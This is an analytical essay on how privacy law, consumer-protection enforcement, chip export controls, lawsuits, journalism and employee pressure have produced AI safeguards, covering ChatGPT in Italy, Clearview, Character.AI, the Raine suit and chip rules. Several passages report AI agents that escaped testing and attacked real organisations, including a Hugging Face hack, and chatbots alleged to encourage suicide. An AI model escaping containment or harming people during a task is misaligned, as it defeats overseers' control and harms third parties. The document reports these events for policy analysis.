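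The request came after the Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House science office raised concerns, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*. Officials apparently wanted to give intelligence agencies time to identify threats before hostile governments and criminals could use the model. OpenAI judged that Sol fell below the "Critical" threshold in the company's framework because it found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers but did not turn them into a complete working attack.

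Accounts differ on how much control officials had over the list of customers. OpenAI wrote only that it had told the government which customers were participating. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved them, and TechSpot described case-by-case approval. On 8 July, 12 days after the preview began, the administration cleared a broad launch.

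The delay gave OpenAI and the government 12 more days for testing, but there is no public evidence that anyone found a fault in that time that OpenAI then fixed. The preview is therefore less well documented as a safeguard than CAISI's work on ChatGPT agent a year earlier, which needed no restriction on customers.

### What the administration has put into practice since

The administration finished its voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline and went through it with companies at the White House three days later. It has not published the text. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in September that officials had not let attendees scan or photograph the final document, so the companies were relying largely on memory. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what was still unknown about the framework on 13 October, including which models it covers.

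Most of what the public knows comes from people who were briefed:

- The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose national security risks, but it defines neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national security risk" clearly.
- Developers submit a model that is as close to launch-ready as possible, and officials from several agencies review it.
- During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed access logs, and employees have limited access to it.
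- The final copy had no process for publicly reporting incidents that a model causes before release.

The limit on employees' access could become the most valuable part. But a model nearly ready for launch has usually been running inside the company for some time, so the limit may come too late to prevent an accident like the Hugging Face attack.

The framework does not cover open-weight models and expressly disclaims any restriction on them after release. Chinese developers such as Moonshot and Alibaba would have little reason to take part anyway. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes a source as saying that the scheme depends on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces", and that "China doesn't care about that". Nolan reports that some American companies that release open models worry that customers may prefer closed models that appear to have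 government approval.

The framework may add little. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that people expected it to mirror evaluations already under way. Outsiders can't check whether it does, because the administration has not said which models have gone through it.

### Whether anyone can refuse

The institutes can't stop a company from releasing a model. Companies can leave their agreements with CAISI at any time, and no regulation lets the centre delay or block a model, as The Next Web explains. AISI also depends on agreements. A draft bill from the House Science Committee (2026) would write CAISI's testing process into law, but the agreements would stay voluntary.

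An institute's finding has more effect when another part of the government can act on it. In June, for example, CAISI tested the new Fable 5 classifier while the Commerce Department kept the model offline.

It is less clear whether companies can refuse, and this seems to have changed during 2026. Before that spring, pre-release testing in the United States looked voluntary. Google, Microsoft and xAI did not sign agreements until May, 20 months after the first ones, and the government is not known to have punished any of them for the delay. When they signed, alarm about Mythos was growing and the White House was drafting its order, so they may have done so partly because of pressure.

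The GPT-5.6 request came two weeks after the order that took Fable 5 offline. Critics with different politics drew the same conclusion from the two events. The left-leaning Center for American Progress calls the result a licensing system that is "voluntary" in name only. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, calls it a de facto involuntary regime of licensing or preapproval. In July, a White House official denied that the administration approves releases.

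Some evidence supports the official's side. Nobody ordered OpenAI to do anything, and it had been briefing the government on GPT-5.6 for about a month, so its cooperation began before the Fable 5 order. OpenAI also gave a commercial reason for agreeing, calling a short preview the "strongest path to broader availability".

That reason supports the critics at least as much, because it implies that refusing would have put the broader launch at risk. OpenAI seems to have chosen to brief officials, but it had not planned to limit the launch to 20 customers. Axios reported that the company had expected it might have to stagger the release, but not restrictions this severe. OpenAI also said publicly that such a process should not "become the long-term default". The request was probably not legally binding, but OpenAI probably had little practical choice about complying.

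The strongest evidence would be a company that refused and launched anyway, but no frontier developer is known to have tried this since June. If the administration punished a company for doing so, the company would have no published standard to hold officials to. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to give the president a temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure and court review. This would make the compulsion more explicit, but it would also let a developer appeal.

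## Privacy, consumer protection and export control law

AISI and CAISI need a developer's agreement to test an unreleased model, but some older regulators can act without a company's consent, using powers that legislators created before ChatGPT existed. A data protection authority can order a company to stop using people's data, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can take action against businesses that deceive their customers, and the US Commerce Department can block chip exports.

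In a typical case, someone complains or the regulator opens an inquiry, officials identify an existing duty the company may have breached, they obtain an order or settlement, and the company changes its product. Only the last step produces a safeguard, and many cases never reach it.

### Italy takes on ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023 a fault in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later the Italian data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to temporarily stop processing the data of people in Italy, as Liguori and Foco (2023) describe in *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation*. The Garante applied the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which requires a company to have a legal basis for using personal data and to tell people what it does with the data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT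 in Italy.

The Garante's *ChatGPT*, a notice of 12 April, set out what OpenAI had to do to return. The service came back on 28 April, with changes that Lewis Silkin (2023), a law firm, and iubenda's *OpenAI to lift ban on ChatGPT in Italy* describe:

| The Garante's condition | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|
| Explain to users and non-users how ChatGPT uses personal data | It published a notice |
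| Stop citing its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data | It cited its legitimate interests instead |
| Let people correct false statements about themselves, or erase them if correction is impossible | It offered erasure and said correction was not yet possible |
| Let people object to the use of their data for training | It added a form for Europeans |
| Ask users' age, and have a real age-verification system by 30 September | It asked for a date of birth and blocked children under 13 |

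The order clearly caused most of this, because the changes match the regulator's list and OpenAI made them while it was shut out of a large market. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) goes further and says none of it would have happened voluntarily, which is probably too strong. OpenAI had stopped training on its business customers' data by default at the start of March, before the fault occurred. Some of the new information also reached users outside Europe, according to the Italian news agency ANSA (2023).

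The age check was the weakest change, because a child can type a false date of birth. In December 2024 the Garante announced a €15 million fine against OpenAI for poor age verification and other failings, and ordered the company to run a six-month publicity campaign.

A Rome court annulled the fine and the campaign on 18 March 2026. PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15m fine and it wasn't even close* (2026) explains that under the GDPR, a company with a main office in the EU answers to the regulator in that office's country for its cross-border use of data. OpenAI had no such office when ChatGPT launched, so any national regulator could act. But the Irish regulator recognised OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary as its European base in February 2024, and the court held that unfinished cases then passed to Ireland. The Garante signed its decision nearly nine months later, when, under that ruling,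 it no longer had authority over the case. The court did not rule on whether OpenAI had broken the law.

The fine did not stand, but the emergency order had already led to changes in ChatGPT. No other European authority had reached a final decision on ChatGPT's launch period by the time of the ruling.

### Other orders in Europe

The Garante has used its emergency power against other chatbots, with mixed results. In February 2023, it blocked the companion app Replika from using Italians' data. *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026) reports a later fine of €5 million.

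DeepSeek reacted very differently from OpenAI. In January 2025, the Garante asked the Chinese company about its use of data, and a day later its app disappeared from Italian app stores (CPO Magazine, *Deepseek Disappears From App Stores in Italy as Data Protection Authority Investigates*). The company told the Garante that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The Garante (2025) called this reply "entirely unsatisfactory" and on 30 January ordered a block. The block prevented DeepSeek from collecting some Italians' data but did not improve the chatbot.

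Ireland's Data Protection Commission supervises many of the largest American technology companies, because they have their European headquarters there. It mostly gets changes by negotiating:

- In June 2024 Meta agreed to pause its plan to train models on Europeans' public posts. It went ahead in May 2025 with clearer notices, an easier way to object and filters on what the models produce.
- In August 2024 the commission asked the Irish High Court to stop X from using Europeans' posts to train the chatbot Grok. X gave up the data in question within weeks, but this covered only about three months of posts.
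- In November 2026 the commission objected to training on information about other people that X's agent, Grok Bot, had gathered. X suspended the practice, according to EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request* (2026).

On 4 December the Data Protection Commission disclosed in its *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026) that it had been talking to several global companies about agents and training.

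These interventions seem to matter more than Ireland's fines. The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026) puts the commission's fines, for all kinds of breach, at about €4.5 billion and the amount paid at barely €20 million, less than 0.5%. A court must confirm each fine before it is due, so a company can delay payment for years by appealing, but it can't as easily wait out an order that takes its product off the market.

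### Clearview AI and the Illinois biometric law

Clearview AI sells a search engine for faces, built from photographs it copied from public websites. A customer uploads a picture of a stranger and gets other pictures of that person, with links to where they appeared. After the *New York Times* exposed the company in January 2020, people sued it under the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008. The law requires a company to notify people and get their written consent before it collects their faceprints. Victims can sue for $1,000 per negligent violation and $5,000 per intentional or reckless one.

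BuzzFeed News reported in May 2020 that Clearview had told an Illinois court it was cancelling the accounts of all customers outside government. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued the company later that month, and a consent order of 11 May 2022 made the change binding. ACLU of Illinois' *In Big Win, Settlement Ensures Clearview AI Complies* lists the terms. The order bars Clearview from offering its database to most private companies or individuals anywhere in the United States. It also bars the company from selling access to the Illinois police for five years, and requires it to let Illinois residents block their faces from search results.

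The settlement narrowed Clearview's set of customers but did not stop the surveillance, and government agencies can search its database. Clearview may also still serve banks and sell its algorithm without the database, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Clearview AI agrees to limit sales of its facial recognition database*. The database grew from about 20 billion images at the time of the settlement to more than 60 billion by March 2025, according to the National Law Review.

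A separate class action restricted the company even less. In March 2025 a judge approved a settlement that gave the people in the database a 23% stake in Clearview and put no new limits on its business. The Seventh Circuit threw out that approval on 13 July 2026 in *In re Clearview AI*. The court accepted paying victims in equity, but objected that Illinois residents would have received ten shares for every one that went to people in most other states, and that nobody had represented the people in those other states in negotiating the split.

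European regulators have fined Clearview far more, with little visible effect. Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million in 2022, and the Netherlands added €30.5 million in 2024. Clearview has no office in the EU and has disputed that European law applies to it. Britain's £7.5 million fine of May 2022 is still in the courts. The ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025) reports that the regulator won on jurisdiction in October 2025, but Clearview got permission to appeal in December. RPC's *US-based Clearview AI is caught by the reach of UK data protection* (2026) points out that the tribunal had not decided whether the fine itself should stand. Illinois plaintiffs probably did better because American courts can reach the company's assets and managers.

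In 2021, months after a $650 million settlement under the Illinois law, Facebook decided to shut down its face recognition system. The law still threatens large companies. On 30 September 2026, a judge refused to end a suit against Apple over faceprints in its Photos app, ruling that encrypted data in the cloud still counts as Apple's (Rijo, 2026, *Apple loses bid to end Illinois suit over faceprints in iPhone Photos*). But the threat is shrinking because Illinois amended the law in 2024 to limit damages. Law360's *Biggest Illinois Decisions Of 2026* (2026) reports that an appeals court has applied the amendment to older cases, which experts expect to reduce settlements.

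### The Federal Trade Commission

The FTC can act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something important to them. It is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh.

The agency's most original remedy is to make a company delete a model trained on data it should not have had, because deleting only the data would let the company keep most of the benefit. Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, had used customers' pictures to develop face recognition. In January 2021 it agreed to delete the resulting models, as well as the photos of people who had closed their accounts. In March 2022 WW, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to pay $1.5 million and delete models built on data it had collected from children without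 their parents' consent.

In December 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid agreed to an FTC order that banned it from using face recognition for security for five years. The FTC alleged that the system had wrongly flagged thousands of customers as likely shoplifters, more often in mostly Black and Asian neighbourhoods. But Rite Aid had already switched the cameras off in 2020, while Reuters was investigating them. The order kept the system from coming back, but Reuters probably deserves more of the credit for stopping it.

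All of these were narrow systems. The FTC is not known to have ordered a frontier developer to delete a general-purpose model. Such an order could destroy an investment of hundreds of millions of dollars.

In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI's developer, to explain how they test companion chatbots and limit harm to children. It used its power to study an industry, so the companies had to answer questions but did not have to change anything. Several added protections for teenagers that autumn, but they also faced lawsuits from bereaved parents, so it is unclear how much the inquiry contributed.

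Meanwhile, the FTC was easing enforcement in other areas. President Trump's AI plan of July 2025 called for a review of FTC orders that burdened AI innovation. That December, the agency cancelled its 2024 order against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake customer reviews.

The FTC changed direction again after AI agents escaped from tests in 2026. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026) reported on 30 September that the agency had opened an investigation that summer, and CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reported that it issued subpoenas in October. Existing law may fit these incidents badly, because the known victims were mostly other organisations, not customers of Anthropic or OpenAI. Deception could be easier to argue if a company's conduct fell short of what it had told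 the public about its safety measures, though such cases would also give companies a reason to promise less.

### The chip rules

Export controls apply to the hardware used to train and run AI models. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricts chips based on a score called total processing performance. The score is roughly a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. Nvidia's H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800.

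Nvidia and the government have repeatedly reacted to each other:

| Date | US government action | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for exports to China of chips that were both fast and quick to exchange data with other chips | Nvidia sold China the A800 and H800, which exchange data more slowly |
| October 2023 | Licences for any data-centre chip scoring 4,800 or more, and for some weaker ones | Nvidia designed the H20, which scores about 2,400 |
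| April 2025 | Licences for the H20 too | The government relented in July and later asked for 15% of the revenue |
| December 2025 | Permission to sell the H200, which scores as high as the H100, for a 25% cut | China could legally buy chips more than three times over the 2023 limit, with US approval |
| November 2026 | Licences for chips in data centres that Chinese companies use remotely | Existing data centres got 90 days to obtain a licence |

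Before the last of these rules, a Chinese company could often rent a chip abroad that it could not buy, because BIS did not control cloud computing. The new rule controls the chip itself. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a seller anywhere in the world now needs a licence if it knows the chips will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies based in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule also covers chips that change use after the sale. It adds licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies there, and formally removes most of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025.

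"Significant" means a combined score above 12,000,000, or about 760 H100s. At 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second each, those chips would take about ten years to perform 10^26 operations. Because the limit is far below what a frontier training run requires, it is harder for a Chinese developer to assemble enough computing power by renting from several data centres. BIS also counts linked data centres as one.

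### Smuggling and China's computing power

Nobody knows how many restricted chips reach China illegally. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand in 2024. Its middle estimate, 140,000, is therefore a rough guess. Prosecutors have documented individual schemes, including one in December 2025 that involved at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, describes reports of $12 billion in chip deals between Nvidia and a company called Megaspeed, and suspicions that some of the chips went to China. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the November rule the first policy response to the wider scandal at Nvidia.

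The controls seem to have limited China's computing power. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the large AI clusters it could identify, and China about 15%. Its data missed most of the world's clusters and could easily undercount secret Chinese ones. In June 2025, a senior Commerce Department official told Congress that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money.

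The effect on Chinese models is smaller. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, the chip Nvidia designed to comply with the first rule, and its R1 model roughly matched OpenAI's o1 within months. By Epoch AI's estimate, Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and 2025. This suggests that a large disadvantage in computing power produces only a modest delay, at least while Chinese developers can learn from published research and from the outputs of American models. It doesn't prove the controls failed, since the gap might have been smaller without them.

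### Whether chip controls are AI safeguards

Supporters argue that export controls are safety measures. According to its text, the November rule will make it harder for companies in "countries of concern" to train advanced models on American chips, which should leave hostile governments with fewer models to use for cyberattacks or weapons. Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued in January 2025 that well-enforced controls could keep the United States and its allies ahead in AI. A lead could also give American developers time to work on safety without losing their position. A benefit that supporters mention less often is that the rule requires data centres to find out who their large customers are, much as the Biden administration's unfinished rule would have required of cloud companies.

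The opposing view is that chip export controls are trade and military measures with a safety argument attached. No chip rule requires anyone to test a model, add a classifier or report an accident. A Chinese developer with fewer chips also has less computing power for safety research, and may be more tempted to skip that research to catch up. The controls also give China a reason to build its own chip industry, which would eventually remove America's leverage, and they may make cooperation on AI risks harder. Nvidia's Jensen Huang called the controls a failure in 2025, but he had an obvious commercial interest in ending them, just as Anthropic had in keeping its rivals short of chips.

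I think chip controls are a safeguard of uncertain strength against misuse by particular governments. They protect against accidents or loss of control only if the leading developers use their extra time to be more careful, which the rules don't require. The government's willingness to allow H200 sales for a share of the revenue also suggests that safety was not always its main concern.

### Months or years

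Old laws can produce a change very quickly, but only in some cases:

| Route | Start | Change in the product or in access to it | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek in Italy | Request for information, January 2025 | App leaves Italian app stores | 1 day |
| ChatGPT in Italy | Data breach, March 2023 | New notices, objection form and age question | 39 days |
| Everalbum | NBC News report, May 2019 | Agreement to delete models | 20 months |
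| Clearview and the ACLU | Lawsuit, May 2020 | Binding ban on most private customers | 24 months |
| Renting restricted chips | First chip rule, October 2022 | Licences for remote access | 49 months |
| *New statute:* California's SB 53 | First bill (SB 1047), February 2024 | Law in effect, January 2026 | 23 months |
| *New statute:* EU duties on general-purpose models | Proposal of the AI Act, April 2021 | Duties apply, August 2025 | 51 months |

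Cases moved quickly when a regulator could stop a service at once and argue about the law later. When a company could keep operating during the dispute, applying an old law took about as long as California needed to write a new one. This comparison understates the time the old laws took, because it leaves out the years legislators spent passing them.

How quickly regulators can act under these laws depends on whether they can find an existing legal duty that covers the problem. The Garante could act on ChatGPT's handling of personal data but had no comparable power over a chatbot that explained how to make a weapon. Privacy and consumer law therefore mostly apply to present harms. They have come closest to addressing frontier risks in the FTC's investigation of the escaped agents, which started only after the agents had attacked real organisations.

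Officials also have wide discretion over when to use these laws. Within about a year, the FTC cancelled one AI order and opened its largest AI investigation under the same statute. Commerce used export law to take Fable 5 offline in June, and it issued the November rule without inviting comments. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote that rule. Companies can challenge such decisions, but three years passed between the first Italian order and the Rome court's decision that the wrong regulator had issued the fine.

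## Lawsuits, campaigns, journalists and employees

Regulators often learn of a problem from people outside government. Journalists, for example, were the first to expose Clearview AI and Everalbum. Reporters, plaintiffs, campaigners and employees put pressure on a company by publishing evidence that harms it, for example by leading to damages, a hearing in Congress or the loss of recruits to a rival. Companies tend to give way when holding out would harm them more than making the fix, so similar pressure can produce a safeguard within a week in one case and none in another.

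### Character.AI and its young users

Character.AI runs chatbots that play fictional characters. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of intense conversations with one of them. That October, his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google, which had licensed Character.AI's technology.

| Date | Pressure | What Character.AI did |
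|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Garcia sues | Announces a pop-up with a suicide-prevention hotline, and limits on sexual content for minors |
| December 2024 | Two Texas families sue | Announces a separate model for teenagers |
| March 2025 | Lawsuits continue | Offers parents a weekly summary of a teenager's use |
| May 2025 | A judge lets most of Garcia's claims proceed | Announces no major change |
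| September 2025 | More families sue, and the FTC opens its inquiry into companion chatbots | Announces no major change |
| October 2025 | Two senators propose banning AI companions for minors | The next day, announces an end to open-ended chat for under-18s |
| November 2025 | | The ban takes effect on the 25th |

eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors* dates the first limits to the very day that Garcia sued. Nobody designs and builds such features in a day, so at least some of the work must have started earlier. The suit probably determined when the company announced them, and it may have known that a suit or a newspaper story was coming.

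The evidence is better for the teenage model. Axios' *Character.AI releases new safety features amid second lawsuit* (2024) reports that the company said on 12 December that it had developed the model in the past month. The work therefore came after Garcia's suit but mostly before the Texas one, which families had filed days before the announcement. Garcia's suit passes a hoop test because it came early enough to have caused the work. The Texas suit fails the test, although it may have hurried the announcement.

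The ban on open-ended chat had too many possible causes to attribute to one. By then the company faced several lawsuits, questions from the FTC, a Senate bill and unflattering news stories, some of which Fortune (2025) describes. In a statement quoted by Movieguide, the company cited news reports and regulators' questions but not the lawsuits. A defendant has an obvious reason not to credit the people suing it. The families had also supplied much of the evidence that reporters and officials were asking about, so the lawsuits deserve some credit even if the company's stated reasons were true.

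The ban went further than any other step a large chatbot company had taken for minors, but it works only if Character.AI can tell who is a minor. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported that child safety advocates praised it while others questioned the plan for checking ages.

### The Raine case and ChatGPT's parental controls

On 26 August 2025, Matt and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. Tech Justice Law Project's *From Homework Help to Suicide Planning* (2025) sets out their allegation that ChatGPT encouraged and assisted his suicide. OpenAI denies responsibility.

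OpenAI's own posts make it possible to check what it was planning before the suit:

- On 4 August, OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) introduced reminders to take a break and described work on detecting distress. It did not mention parental controls.
- On 26 August, hours after the Raines sued, OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) promised parental controls "soon".
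- On 2 September, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) promised them within a month and stated that work on features for families had begun "earlier this year".
- On 29 September OpenAI launched them.

If the statement of 2 September is true, the controls did not originate with the suit. OpenAI had an interest in saying so, but the timing makes it believable, because 34 days is very little time to design, test and release linked family accounts with alerts for parents. I think the suit more likely brought the controls forward by some weeks or months, and perhaps prompted the alerts, which fit the Raines' complaint closely. In its post of 26 August, OpenAI said it had planned to say more after its next major update, but that "recent heartbreaking cases" had persuaded it to speak sooner. It was also under pressure from a letter of 25 August, in which 44 attorneys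 general warned AI companies about harm to children.

The family got only part of what it wanted. The Los Angeles Times (2025) listed the changes that the suit sought, and OpenAI's response to each was weaker:

| What the Raines asked for | What OpenAI introduced |
|---|---|
| Mandatory age verification | Software that estimates a user's age, which OpenAI began rolling out in January 2026 |
| Parental consent and controls for minors | Controls that work only if a parent and teenager link their accounts, with no requirement of consent |
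| An automatic end to conversations about methods of suicide or self-harm | Routing of some sensitive conversations to a slower reasoning model, and alerts to linked parents |

Parents who link accounts can also set quiet hours and turn off voice mode, image generation and the chatbot's memory, as HLTH (2025) reported. The age-estimation plan was to treat users whose age was uncertain as teenagers, which would protect children whose parents never use the settings.

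In the 26 August post, OpenAI also admitted that its safeguards become less reliable in long conversations, because parts of the model's safety training may degrade. ChatGPT might give a hotline number at first but, many messages later, give an answer that broke its rules. Outsiders could hardly have established this themselves, but once they knew about it, other developers and researchers could test for the same weakness.

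A suit against one company may also affect its competitors. ETCentric's *OpenAI Announces Plans for New ChatGPT Parental Controls* cites a *New York Times* comparison of OpenAI's plan with the controls that Character.AI introduced after Garcia sued. OpenAI may not have copied them, though, since parental controls have existed on phones and games consoles for years.

### Whether a chatbot is a product

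Garcia's case produced the most important ruling so far. If a chatbot is a product, a plaintiff can argue that its design was defective without proving that the developer was careless, but the First Amendment may block the claim if the chatbot's answers are protected speech.

On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the federal trial court in Orlando let most of the case go ahead. She treated the app as a product under Florida law for claims about defects in its design, but not for claims about the ideas in its conversations. She dismissed one claim, intentional infliction of emotional distress, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025).

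In the Associated Press account carried by MTSU, a Tennessee university, Conway said only that she was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's outputs were speech "at this stage". She also accepted that the company could invoke its users' right to receive those outputs. Some summaries made the ruling sound broader. Mealey's, a legal news service, reported in *Judge* (2025) that she had found the outputs are not protected speech. FIRE, a free-speech group, objects in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* that her analysis was cursory and that courts have rejected similar claims against other media for decades.

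The parties settled the case in January 2026, before an appeals court could rule on the question. The settlement also covered suits in Florida, New York, Colorado and Texas, according to *When Chatbots Talk*, an essay on the ruling. A settlement spares grieving families years of litigation, but it leaves most of the companies' internal documents unread. It also leaves other judges free to ignore Conway's reasoning, because one trial judge's ruling doesn't bind them.

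### The states sue OpenAI

In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. On 14 October, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued in their own state's courts. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found large identical passages in these eight complaints. The eight states have the same lawyers.

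The states mainly claim that OpenAI told the public ChatGPT was safe when it was not. They say it encouraged suicide and violence, gave dangerous medical advice and reinforced delusions. They also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent. The claim about safety avoids some of the difficulty in Garcia's case because the states can challenge OpenAI's own statements about ChatGPT as well as the chatbot's output.

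The suits also cover escaped agents. The states cite the Hugging Face hack, and Iowa brings a separate claim over how OpenAI tests autonomous agents. A state court could therefore examine how OpenAI contains its agents under a consumer law, although California told reporters that the hack fell below the reporting threshold in its frontier law.

The possible penalties are large. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) notes that a similar strategy won $942 million from Meta, whereas SB 53 allows at most $1 million per violation. But 42 attorneys general joined the litigation against Meta in 2023, while only eight are suing OpenAI, seven of them Republicans. A wider coalition would be harder for the company to outlast.

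These suits are too recent to have changed much. OpenAI responded that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and pointed to existing features. It had launched ChatGPT for Teens, with stricter defaults and parental controls, in August, after Florida sued but before the other eight did. The number of private suits was also growing at the time. California courts have combined many of the private cases into one proceeding, and four more plaintiffs sued on the same day as the states.

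Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants any federal AI law to leave this kind of liability intact, but he does not think liability is enough to ensure safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees on both points. A lawsuit needs an injured plaintiff and a defendant that can pay, so it usually begins only after someone has been harmed.

### Face recognition and the protests of 2020

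Campaigners can put pressure on companies without going to court. In 2018 the ACLU revealed that Amazon was selling its face recognition software, Rekognition, to police. The ACLU then ran photographs of every member of Congress through the software, which wrongly matched 28 of them to police mugshots. In January 2019 Raji and Buolamwini published an audit that included Rekognition's error rates for darker-skinned women.

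Amazon disputed the methods of both tests and kept selling the product. In May 2019, about 2% of shareholder votes supported a proposal to stop sales to governments.

On 25 May 2020, a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd, and protests against police racism spread across the United States. On 8 June, IBM told Congress that it no longer offered general-purpose face recognition. On 10 June, Amazon announced a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition. The next day, Microsoft promised not to sell face recognition to American police departments until a national law governed it.

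Three rivals acted within four days, two weeks after the murder, which is strong evidence that the protests caused the timing. The audits can't explain the timing, because Amazon had known about them for 17 months. But protesters were angry about policing in general, and without the audits the companies could have responded with only donations and statements. The researchers and the ACLU had already identified a specific product and fault.

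The moratoria also cost the three companies little, because none of them depended on selling face recognition to police. Microsoft said it was not selling the technology to American police departments anyway. Specialists such as Clearview, which had far more to lose, did not join the moratoria, so police could still buy from them.

### OpenAI's restructuring

Campaigners have more influence when they can take their evidence to an official with power over the company. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and in December 2024 it proposed turning its business into a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public purpose) that the nonprofit would no longer control. The attorneys general of California and Delaware supervise charities and could have sued to stop the plan.

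Dozens of California nonprofits asked their attorney general to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. In April 2025, former OpenAI employees, academics and others published *Not For Private Gain*, a letter that asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to keep the nonprofit in control of the company. Elon Musk was also suing to block OpenAI's restructuring.

On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control, and it attributed the decision to conversations with civic leaders and the two attorneys general. This is close to conclusive evidence that outside pressure influenced the decision. In October both attorneys general let a revised plan go ahead on the conditions that the nonprofit's safety committee can halt a model's release and that the directors of the business consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits, in decisions about safety and security.

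The critics did not get everything they wanted, since OpenAI dropped the cap on investors' returns. The committee has formal power, but its members must be willing to use it against a company whose success also makes the nonprofit richer.

### Two press investigations

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in *Vox* that OpenAI made departing employees choose between promising never to criticise the company and possibly losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, had refused to sign, although the shares made up most of his family's wealth. Altman replied the next day that the company had never taken anyone's shares back and would correct the paperwork. Piper then published documents that executives had signed. Six days after her first story, OpenAI told former employees that it would not enforce the promise.

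Dropping that promise let people who knew the company talk about it, though it didn't directly make any model safer. OpenAI could also concede this easily, because enforcing the clause would have confirmed the story and alarmed the staff it wanted to keep.

There is clearer evidence that reporting prompted a change to Meta's chatbots. In August 2025 Jeff Horwitz of Reuters obtained internal guidelines that permitted the chatbots to hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and said it had removed those passages after Reuters asked about them. Reuters's questions are the most likely explanation for the removal, since Meta's staff had approved the text and the company had given no sign of reviewing it before then.

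Deleting a passage from a guideline doesn't retrain a chatbot. The safeguard came two weeks after the story, when Meta said it was training its chatbots not to discuss self-harm, suicide, eating disorders or inappropriate romance with teenagers. Senator Josh Hawley was already investigating by then, so some of the credit belongs to him.

In both cases the reporter had a document. Companies can dispute an anonymous complaint for months, but they can't easily dispute their own paperwork.

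### The letter on a right to warn

Kokotajlo was among the 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind who published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* on 4 June 2024, less than two weeks after OpenAI gave up the non-criticism clause. They asked AI companies for four things:

- No agreements that forbid criticism over risks.
- An anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and independent experts.
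- A culture that allows open criticism.
- No retaliation against employees who go public after other routes have failed.

OpenAI had already conceded most of the first request, under pressure from Piper. It gave staff an anonymous hotline but no route to independent experts. California's SB 53 later required large developers to have an anonymous internal channel and protected some employees who report severe risks to the authorities. Neither the companies nor California granted the general protection for going public that the signatories had requested.

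### Employees' bargaining power

Employees have the most power when they can credibly threaten to leave. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, and more than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft unless he returned. He was back within five days. In this case, though, employees used their power to overrule the board that was supposed to oversee the company.

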